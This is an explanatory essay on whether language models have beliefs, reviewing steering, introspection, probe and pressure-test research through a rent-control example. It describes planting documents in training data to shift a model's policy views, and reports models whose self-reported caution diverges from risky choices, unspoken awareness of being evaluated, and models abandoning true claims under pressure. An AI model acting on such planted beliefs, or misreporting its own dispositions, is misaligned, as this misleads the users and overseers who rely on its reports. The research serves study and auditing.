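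A researcher could use this method to plant reports that rent caps had emptied apartment buildings in a city. The documents should contain no policy opinions or survey answers. If the model then rated rent control lower and wrote more critical articles about it, it would be less likely to have learned the two changes separately than if it had been trained on opinions. Separate learning would still be possible, because critical articles often cite such facts and the model may have learned to associate those facts with criticism.

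### Pushing on a model from inside

Steering doesn't require retraining. At each layer of a language model, a long list of numbers represents each piece of the text. To find a direction for risk-taking, a researcher can run the model on descriptions of daring people and of cautious people, average the lists for each group, and subtract the cautious average from the daring one to get *v*. While the model runs, she replaces its list *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength of the push. A negative *α* pushes towards caution.

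She can add the same *v* while the model fills in a questionnaire in one conversation and while it makes decisions in another. Neither prompt mentions the change, so the model isn't following an instruction to behave differently. The weights don't change, and the effect ends when she stops adding *v*.

It is hard to know what *v* contains. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports that steering three models towards claiming consciousness also made them more likely to endorse belief in God and the supernatural. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) built a similar direction for two open models and also tested its effect on plainly false claims, such as holding a passport or a driver's license. In one model, steering changed agreement with claims to have feelings by 3.5 points on a scale from 0 to 9, and agreement with the false claims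 by 3.4. The direction seems to have made that model affirm almost anything about itself. Asking only about mental traits would not have revealed this, and nearly all the examples used to build the direction concerned mental traits.

### Separate directions for reports and choices

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether one internal state drives both self-reports and behavior in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They steered four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured risk-taking behavior with the card game from the group's earlier work and a second game in which each pump of a balloon earns more but may burst it. They measured self-reports with a general personality questionnaire and one about willingness to take specific risks.

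The researchers built directions in nine ways, which fall into four families. The first used instructions for a game, such as "Take maximum risks". The second used descriptions of risk-takers, and the third used broad personality profiles that never mention risk. For the fourth, they instead sorted game situations by how many cards the model itself was inclined to turn over, and compared its activity in the bold cases with its activity in the cautious ones.

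Steering a model in any direction disturbs it somewhat, so the researchers also steered with random directions for comparison. The table gives the median effect of each family as a multiple of the typical spread among random directions. The researchers counted an effect as real only if it was more than about 3.5 times that spread.

| Source of the direction | Effect on choices | Effect on self-reports |
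|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risky activities) |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Directions derived from the models' self-descriptions changed how the models described themselves but did not change their choices in any of the 40 tests. Directions derived from their choices had nearly the opposite effect. Applying the self-description directions more strongly did not make them affect behaviour.

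Only the instructions seemed to change both the report and the behaviour, and much of that effect came from their wording. "Flip as many cards as possible" is a request for a large number as well as for risk. The researchers identified twelve such shortcuts, including a preference for larger quantities, and subtracted them from the directions. The directions from the instructions then kept only 32% of their effect on choices, and at no strength was that effect distinguishable from the effect of random directions. Directions from the models' own choices kept 74% of their effect.

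The researchers used the same kind of subtraction to see whether the directions that move self-reports overlap with those that move choices. If *q* is a direction of length 1, the part of *v* that lies along it is (*v* · *q*)*q*, where *v* · *q* means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. Subtracting that part from *v* leaves a direction that no longer pushes along *q*. After they removed everything shared with the self-report directions, the choice directions kept 92% to 97% of their effect.

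Kocielnik and colleagues could therefore combine a direction that affects reports with one that affects choices, and control the two outputs almost independently. When both directions pushed the same way, reports and choices moved together in 91% of cases. When the researchers reversed the direction for reports, the two outputs moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. A model could thus report more caution while taking more risks. In some models, the opposed combinations were slightly less effective. In Mistral's Ministral, they worked 29 percentage points less often than the matched ones, and the effect was greater where the direction for choices also shifted self-reports the same way. The researchers conclude that reports and behaviour are linked, but too weakly for a self-report to be a safe guide to behaviour.

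The evidence so far counts against the single-belief account of risk-taking in these models. If the account were right, some direction should move both the report and the behaviour for reasons other than wording, but nine attempts to find one failed. Another attempt might succeed, and directions that are separate where the researchers add them could still have a common source earlier in the network.

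The models may also have no general attitude to risk that their self-reports could describe, accurately or not. Directions built from choices in one game had only 7% as much effect in the other. The directions therefore acted more like an inclination to turn over more cards than a general willingness to take risks. People's risk-taking also varies across domains, though it has a general component.

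It is uncertain how far this extends to rent control. Risk-taking is only one trait, the models are much smaller than the leading chatbots, and the games measured single decisions, not articles. A preference may also work differently from a factual belief. A model that has learned what happened to rents in some city could use that information in a rating, an article and a plan for tenants. There is no obvious reason why its answers to a questionnaire about thrill-seeking and its choices in a card game must come from the same source. Nobody has run the equivalent of the nine-direction experiment on claims about policy.

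The training experiments, in which reports and choices did move together, are consistent with this result. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that training on risky choices may strengthen a previously weak link between a model's reports and its choices. In that case, the agreement that Betley and colleagues found would be partly due to the training, and would be weak evidence about whether the original model's self-reports depended on what drove its choices.

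### Reading a belief without asking for it

A researcher can try to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity instead of asking for them. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, measure what they call belief dominance. For example, they tell the model that the capital of France is New York, ask it for the capital of France, and let it reason before it answers. They then copy its internal activity at one moment into a second run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the second run produces text about Paris, they count Paris as present at that moment.

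Repeating this across many layers and moments gives the share in which each answer is present. If Paris is present in 60% of them and New York in 15%, the difference is 0.45. This was the median difference between the correct answer and a false one for Google's Gemma 3 when the prompt contained no false claim. When the prompt contained a claim that the false answer was correct, Gemma's median dropped to −0.35, while Llama's dropped only from 0.61 to 0.21. Attributing the claim to an encyclopedia lowered the difference more than attributing it to an anonymous Reddit post.

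The researchers also took internal activity that encoded the answer the model had *not* chosen and added it back at intervals while the model reasoned. Across two models and two tasks, this moved the balance between the answers in the intended direction 66.7% to 85.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These shifts counted even if the model kept its original answer. But the intervention also changed some final answers when the researchers held the written reasoning fixed, so it didn't work only by altering the text the model then read.

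In a related experiment, the report also changed. The researchers gave Gemma 30 questions labeled with its own belief dominance for the false answer (low, middle or high), without explaining the labels, and asked it to label new questions. It was right 42% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When the researchers injected activity that encoded the false answer, the share of "high" labels rose from 17% to 47%, while injecting an unrelated belief had little effect.

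Together, the two experiments look like the first outcome, in which report and behavior both respond to the same kind of internal change. A simpler explanation is that injecting "New York" acts like adding "New York" to the prompt, and the labeled examples could have taught the model that prompts pushing a false answer tend to have high labels. Singh and colleagues found this weakness in related labeling experiments, where a classifier that saw only the input could do as well as the model. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues partly answer this objection with their finding that each model predicted its own labels better than the other model's.

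Belief dominance could also be called circular, because Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief by its role in guiding the model. They reply that such a state guides the next steps of writing but need not determine the final decision. That is a fair answer to conceptual circularity, since the experiment could have found no effect on the decision. It is less clear that the measure captures belief, because a model that is rejecting New York also has New York in its activity. Averaging over many moments reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The method also needs competing answers short enough to search for. "Paris" is easy to find in a text, but it isn't obvious what word would reveal a belief that rent caps help tenants.

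### Noticing a planted thought

Other researchers add a concept to a model's internal activity and test whether the model reports it. Lindsey (2026) calls this concept injection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. In one example, he recorded the activity of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on text in capital letters and subtracted its activity on ordinary text. He then told the model that he might inject thoughts into it, added the difference to its activity and asked whether it noticed anything. The model reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

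Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected injected concepts about 20% of the time, with the best choice of layer and injection strength. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a false alarm rate of about zero. It also reports that light training raised detection to 95.5% in a later experiment, so the original rate may understate what models can learn to do.

Lindsey requires an introspective report to be grounded as well as accurate, meaning that it would have been different had the model's internal state been different. When a model calls itself a neural network, the report is accurate but not grounded, because the model is only repeating a phrase it learned in training. The model also must not work out the answer by reading its own output, and it must represent the state as its own before reporting it. Lindsey says he has only indirect evidence that models meet this last requirement.

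Another of his experiments shows why even a grounded report may fail to explain behavior. The researchers put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to write it. Claude normally said it was an accident. When they also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activity, Claude accepted the word as intended. The injection changed Claude's report but not the text of the reply. The report depended on the internal state, as grounding requires, but it was false because the researchers had written the word.

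Models may also register an injection without reporting it. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel et al., 2026) found that a Qwen model denied injections in its answers although its internal activity showed clear signs of them. Those signs faded in the last layers. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection might work raised the share of injections it reported from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by 0.6 percentage points.

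Researchers disagree about whether any of this amounts to observing an internal state. Singh and colleagues found that models couldn't reliably tell an injection from an alteration to the prompt, so the models might be detecting that something is odd without knowing that it is inside them. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reran the existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors account for much of the apparent ability. Only the leading companies can examine the most promising candidates, so he says it is up to them to show that their models are different.

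A rating can help explain an article even if the model gave the rating without introspecting, so the dispute about introspection matters less here. Detecting a concept such as loudness one time in five also falls far short of accurately reporting a view on housing policy.

### Does an internal measure escape the circle?

With an internal measure, researchers don't have to trust the model's own account of its beliefs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train one copy of a model to translate internal activity into ordinary language and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the translation. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the translations indicated that the model believed it was being evaluated when it hadn't said so. However, training rewards the two copies only for accurate reconstruction,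 so a translation could mislead people and still help the second copy. The researchers therefore checked such findings by other methods.

All these measures need some check of this kind because internal activity is unlabeled. A researcher has to decide which pattern counts as the belief that rent caps help tenants, and her evidence is what the model does when the pattern is present. If she finds the pattern by comparing favorable with unfavorable articles and then uses it to explain those articles, her explanation is circular, because its evidence is the articles themselves, just as it would be if she had inferred the belief from them directly. The risk-taking experiment shows how much the starting material matters, since directions changed the kind of output they were derived from, whether descriptions or choices.

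A measure's results may also depend on which internal states it can reach. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that models have a small set of representations available for both report and flexible reasoning, alongside much more automatic processing. A belief in that set could plausibly affect both a model's ratings and its arguments. A slant that arises in the automatic processing might affect every article without appearing in any report, and a tool that reads only the representations available for report could miss it too.

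A researcher can avoid this circularity by finding the pattern in one kind of output and testing it on another. Wu and colleagues did this on a small scale. They estimated a direction for each core belief from 12 questionnaire items about immediate reactions, then added it to an untrained model. Answers to quite different questions shifted too, by up to 30% to 60% of the effect of training. All of those answers were still choices among written replies, so the test didn't cover other behavior.

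For rent control, she could derive a direction from factual questions, such as whether rent caps reduce the number of apartments on the market, without using any ratings or articles. She would first confirm that the direction changes answers to new factual questions about rents but not answers about nuclear power, and that random directions of the same strength don't have this effect. Then she would steer the model while it rates the policy, writes the article and drafts a plan for tenants, each in a separate conversation. If the rating falls but the article and plan don't change, she has good reason to doubt that the belief behind the rating also produces the articles.

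## Is a consistent bias any different from a belief?

A language model might rate "rent caps help tenants" at 6 out of 7 every time, write articles that favor caps and include a cap in every plan it drafts for tenants. A skeptic who calls this a bias rather than a belief has to explain what else a belief requires. Every steady belief produces a consistent bias, meaning a stable lean towards one answer, so the dispute is about whether every consistent bias is a belief. In *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, Wilder notes that some people find it almost obvious that models have beliefs, while others suspect a category error. They disagree partly about models and partly about what a belief is.

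### When the pattern is enough

The philosopher Daniel Dennett would say that a consistent bias need not be any different from a belief. To take what he called the intentional stance is to treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. A person who knows nothing about a chess computer's program can still predict that it will save its threatened queen. Dennett held that any system whose behavior this method predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense.

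Dennett meant that attributing a belief to something should help us predict what we couldn't already predict without it. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but everyone could predict that already. Similarly, if "the model believes that caps help tenants" predicts only more articles in favor of caps, it adds as little as saying that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means a power to cause sleep.

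The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* that believing something is just being disposed to do and experience certain kinds of things. Someone who believes that rent caps help tenants will typically say so, vote accordingly and feel surprised to read that tenants in a capped city are worse off. A person with only some of these tendencies is an in-between case, and there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether she believes it.

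*Superficialism About Belief* illustrates how little inner construction matters on interpretive views like Dennett's. If a figure made of solid balsa wood always acted exactly like someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous, it would have to share that opinion. No such figure is physically possible, but the example shows why people who hold these views aren't troubled that a model only predicts words. Schwitzgebel's own version, though, gives conscious experience a central role. A model that never feels surprise would lack part of the pattern, so it might be an in-between case of belief even if its outward behavior were perfect, and nobody knows how to check whether a model feels anything.

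### Predicting one kind of answer from another

Smolin and Wilder based a measurement on the interpretive view. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might secretly be the werewolf in a party game, and social science experiments whose results the models had to predict. Each case had an unknown yes-or-no answer. The models answered 16 questions about each case. Three were about how likely a "yes" was, and the other 13 called for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

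The researchers assume that a single number between 0 and 1, *z*, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For each decision they estimate *α* and *β* in this formula:

log odds of acting = *α* + *β* × log odds of *z*

The log odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). *β* must be positive, so a higher *z* always makes the action more likely. Suppose *α* is 2.77 and *β* is 2 for screening. A model with a *z* of 0.20 then screens the patient half the time. At 0.40 it screens about 88% of the time, and at 0.10 about 16%.

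Smolin and Wilder fitted these formulas on some of the cases and tested them on new ones. They inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers alone and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. Their main score is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in those models' answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one made no detectable difference.

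A harder test used types of decision that the formulas had not been fitted on. The researchers described the same choice as a probability threshold, as a pair of costs for the two possible errors, and as a bet. For example, a bet that gains 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 point otherwise is worth taking if the probability of illness is above 20%. They fitted the formulas on two of these descriptions, or on two areas, and predicted the answers for the third. For the strongest models, the predictions still ranked the cases almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. Accuracy dropped considerably for weaker models.

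Unlike a restatement of the model's behavior, a hidden number predicts its responses to new prompts. If the number is 0.25, an observer can infer that the model will accept a bet that pays 4 to 1 and decline one that pays 2 to 1, even if she has never seen it bet on patients. She couldn't infer this just from knowing that the model tends to answer 25%. The predictions could also have failed, and they did so more often for weaker models.

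The method also separates two kinds of bias. If a model just tends to recommend tests, *α* for the screening question goes up, but *z* and the bets stay the same. If the model overestimates the risk of kidney disease in smokers, *z* is too high for smokers, and the model's reports, bets and screening decisions shift together. By this standard, the overestimate is a mistaken belief, while the tendency to recommend tests is only a bias.

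For the strongest models, a single stated probability predicted a model's other answers more than 90% as well as all the remaining answers combined. This supports the use of self-reports, at least for questions of this kind. But a high score doesn't show that the belief is specific to the model, since any model that has learned some medicine will rank patients in a similar order. Smolin and Wilder's cases also have right answers, whereas whether the government should cap rents is partly a question of values. Smolin and Wilder accept that a skeptic could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

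### Looking for the belief inside the model

Many philosophers think a belief is an internal representation that has a certain function. On that view, behavior alone can't settle whether a model has one. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking inside the model because its behavior offers limited evidence. Economists can encourage people to state their real probabilities by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein give four criteria for a belief-like representation, and a representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

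Their accuracy criterion requires the representation to mark true claims as true on settled questions. This isn't enough, because the true claims on such questions are also the ones scientists accept and anyone can verify online. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and classifies statements as true or false. It was right more than 80% of the time on common facts, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probe was evidently detecting something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences.

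The coherence criterion addresses that failure. A representation that marks a claim as true should mark its negation as false, treat paraphrases alike and handle combinations of claims. Researchers can check this without knowing the right answers. But a marker for "most Westerners believe this" might also be fairly coherent, so Herrmann and Levinstein also require uniformity, meaning that the same representation works across subjects such as cities, numbers and plants. Uniformity is particularly important for rent control because people dispute whether caps help tenants, so a researcher can't use that claim to test accuracy. She has to find the marker using settled facts and rely on its uniformity when she applies it to rent caps.

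The last criterion, use, requires the model to rely on the representation when it writes. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If a researcher pushes its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends holding a newspaper overhead, she has evidence that the representation affected the advice.

These criteria separate a bias from a belief fairly clearly. A model might have an internal direction that makes any text about housing friendlier to tenants. Steering along it would change what the model writes about rent control, but the direction wouldn't distinguish "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Spain". If the model believes that rent caps help tenants, it should mark that claim as true in the same way it marks other claims.

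Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, used probes to test all four criteria. Large models distinguished true from false claims well, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did. The directions were consistent across subjects when the probes were trained on varied data, but coherence was only moderate. The results were most encouraging for individual attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that, on some standard philosophical accounts, models can hold beliefs. The moderate coherence is a reason for caution, since coherence was the criterion that exposed the earlier probe.

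Schwitzgebel, in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, objects that people who identify beliefs with representations assume too much about how minds work, because they have to specify which representation causes which behavior. A model writing an article on rent control might draw on a stored claim that caps help tenants, that cheap housing helps tenants, or that landlords have too much power. It could behave in every way as if it held a belief without having a single stored entry for it. Herrmann and Levinstein partly accept this, since they present uniformity as a practical requirement that could change as tools improve.

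### Is a stated probability a degree of belief?

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) ask when researchers may attribute credences, or degrees of belief, to a model. They argue that researchers who do this generally mean it literally, since many want to train honest models and distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-calibrated person. A credence in this literal sense is a real mental state that helps cause behavior. Smolin and Wilder infer their quantity *z* from behavior, so finding a *z* doesn't yet establish that the model has such a credence.

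Keeling and Street consider it plausible that models have credences but found the evidence available in 2024 inconclusive. Credences might explain how a model navigates a simulated room, but so might statistical patterns in language. The success of truth probes is also inconclusive, because if a model had something like desires that happened to be stronger for true claims, a probe could predict truth from them too.

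Even if models have credences, the usual measurements may not capture them. A stated number is a random draw from several that the model could have given. Counting how often the model gives the same answer avoids this problem, but the count depends on the temperature, which the researcher chooses. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1 and unrestricted sampling as the least arbitrary choice.

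Reading credences directly from a model's probabilities is also difficult, because the probabilities apply to words rather than claims. If a model gives "yes" 70% and "probably" 12%, there is no obvious way to combine the two into one degree of belief. Smolin and Wilder ask many different questions, which makes their results less dependent on any single word or sampled answer, but this can't show that a mental state lies behind the answers.

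### Evidence and pressure

Another possible difference is that a belief should change in response to good evidence but not to mere pressure. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether models hold on to claims that much of their other knowledge depends on. They challenged 16 models on five claims: that the Earth is round, that 2 + 2 = 4, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Eight of the models were available in October 2025, and the other eight were successors available in February 2026.

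The researchers appealed to friendship, argued that a model can't verify its own training data, and used its earlier concessions against it, but they offered no evidence against the claims. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or explicitly suspended judgment. Every model gave way on some path. The older ones often did so when the user asked them to trust a friend. Some newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted such appeals but gave way to philosophical arguments about whether they could know anything. Models that gave way could have admitted that they couldn't answer the argument and still kept the claim, but none did.

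Sokol and colleagues conclude that these claims were not core beliefs under the conditions they tested. Their criterion is strict, because one lapse in any of five runs of up to 20 turns is enough to rule out a core belief. They don't report how often models lapsed. If a model had an independent 1% chance of giving way in each of 100 replies, it would do so at least once 63% of the time. Replies in one conversation aren't independent, but the example shows how rare lapses could produce the same result as frequent ones. Some models may also have been playing along with the user, although the researchers excluded openly hypothetical replies.

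They did not put people through the same conversations, and they acknowledge that people often rationalize to protect their deepest beliefs, even against good evidence. Some theories require beliefs to respond to evidence and connect properly with other beliefs. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that human mental states meet both conditions imperfectly, and recommends tying belief to action instead. A visitor who sincerely says that a glass walkway is safe may still edge back from the drop, but few people would conclude that she has no beliefs about it.

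A fairer test would therefore measure how a model's resistance varies. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* allows a model to be generally stubborn or deferential, but requires that it not give up confident answers more often than doubtful ones. Stability matters as well as confidence. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the strength of a single belief from its stability within a wider system of beliefs. A rating of 6 for rent caps measures at most the strength. To learn about the stability, a researcher would have to see whether the rating changes when the model reads something that bears on related claims.

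She would also need to test separately how the model responds to evidence, because a model that never changed its answers would pass every test of resistance to pressure. In *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues found inconsistencies in how models revise probabilities when given new evidence. Consistent revision is hard for people too, so a comparison with human subjects would be useful here as well.

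### The beliefs of a character

Some researchers think the beliefs a chatbot expresses belong to a character that the model plays, such as the Assistant. Within the play, Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. His belief doesn't explain why Shakespeare wrote the scene or why an actor playing Othello raises his hand.

A model is more like an improvising author than an actor, because it has no script. An author writing Othello's next line must keep track of what Othello believes, and those beliefs affect the line. The explanation "the Assistant believes that caps help tenants" could therefore identify a real cause of what an article says. But it doesn't explain why training gave the Assistant that opinion, and it may not apply when the model plays another character.

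In a small test, Sokol and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a "friendly" personality and pressed it about the Moon landings until it suspended judgment and offered 50% as a placeholder. They took this as a sign that its usual firmness belonged to a persona. But GPT-5.2 also gave way without the friendly personality in their main experiment, so the test is weak evidence that the personality made the difference.

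Internal measurements have the same problem. A reader commenting on *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a forum post about truth probes, points out that an AI may wear "many masks". A feature that works like a belief under one style of prompt might not do so under another. To test this, a researcher could have the model rate rent caps and write about them as the Assistant, as an adviser to landlords and as a housing economist. If the ratings and articles both change with the character, the Assistant's rating is of little use to an auditor checking a chatbot that a landlords' association has customized.

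A model's belief may also be specific to one conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case five times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped predict those that followed another, so the conversations seem to start from similar views and then diverge. This limits how closely a rating in one conversation can match an article in another, even if the model has a belief in both.

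### Two models with the same correlation

Two hypothetical models, A and B, each show a correlation of 0.90 between their ratings of 20 policy claims and the stance of their articles. Both rate rent caps at 6 and write articles that score +2. A researcher then shows each model a careful study which finds that caps reduced the number of rental homes and left most tenants worse off. She includes the study in the rating conversation and, separately, in the article conversation.

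Model A lowers its rating to 4, and its article scores 0. It also gives a less optimistic answer when she asks how easily a new tenant will find a home in a capped city. Model B still gives a 6 and writes an article that scores +2. When she asks related questions, it agrees both that caps reduce the number of homes for rent and that they don't.

| What a belief requires | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
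| Treating the model as a rational agent predicts what it does | Yes, including its response to the study | Poorly; "it favors rent caps" predicts as much |
| The typical pattern of tendencies | Most of the outward pattern | Part of the pattern, so an in-between case at best |
| An internal marker of truth that guides the writing | Unknown without looking inside | Unknown, but the contradictions count against it |
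| Revision in response to evidence | Yes | No |
| A belief of the model, not just of a character | Unknown until the character changes | Unknown until the character changes |

The correlation is 0.90 for both models, so it can't be used to detect any of these differences. The models differ even on the interpretive view, which seems the least demanding, because the behavior to be predicted includes how each model responds to the study. The initial puzzle described only a model that always rates, writes and chooses the same way, which is too little behavior to settle whether it has a belief.

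Model B's rating could still count as a belief on some accounts, even though Model B doesn't revise it. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how much stability or revision over time a belief requires, and people hold some beliefs dogmatically. But a dogmatic supporter of rent caps would normally attack the study or explain it away, and would try to keep her other claims consistent with her view, while Model B does neither.

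Model A might have responded to the study's critical tone rather than its evidence, since earlier text can pull both ratings and articles towards its own side, as the essays about Putin did with GPT-4o. The researcher could test this by giving the model an equally critical rant with no evidence. If its rating falls to 4 again, it was probably following the tone. If the rating stays near 6, she has better reason to think that the study's evidence made the difference.

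She might now say that Model A *believes* caps help tenants and that Model B is merely biased. These labels are reasonable, but they don't improve the explanation of either model's articles. Calling Model B's lean a belief wouldn't help her predict anything new about its writing. The new information about Model A is in its answers about finding a home and its response to the study, and she could report those results without the word "belief". The word is useful if it leads her to expect something else, such as how Model A would bet on rents in a city about to introduce a cap.

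The study also doesn't prove that Model A's belief produces its articles. She had to put it into both prompts, so it could have changed the rating and the article separately. Ruling that out would require intervening on the model's internal state, as in the steering experiments on risk-taking.
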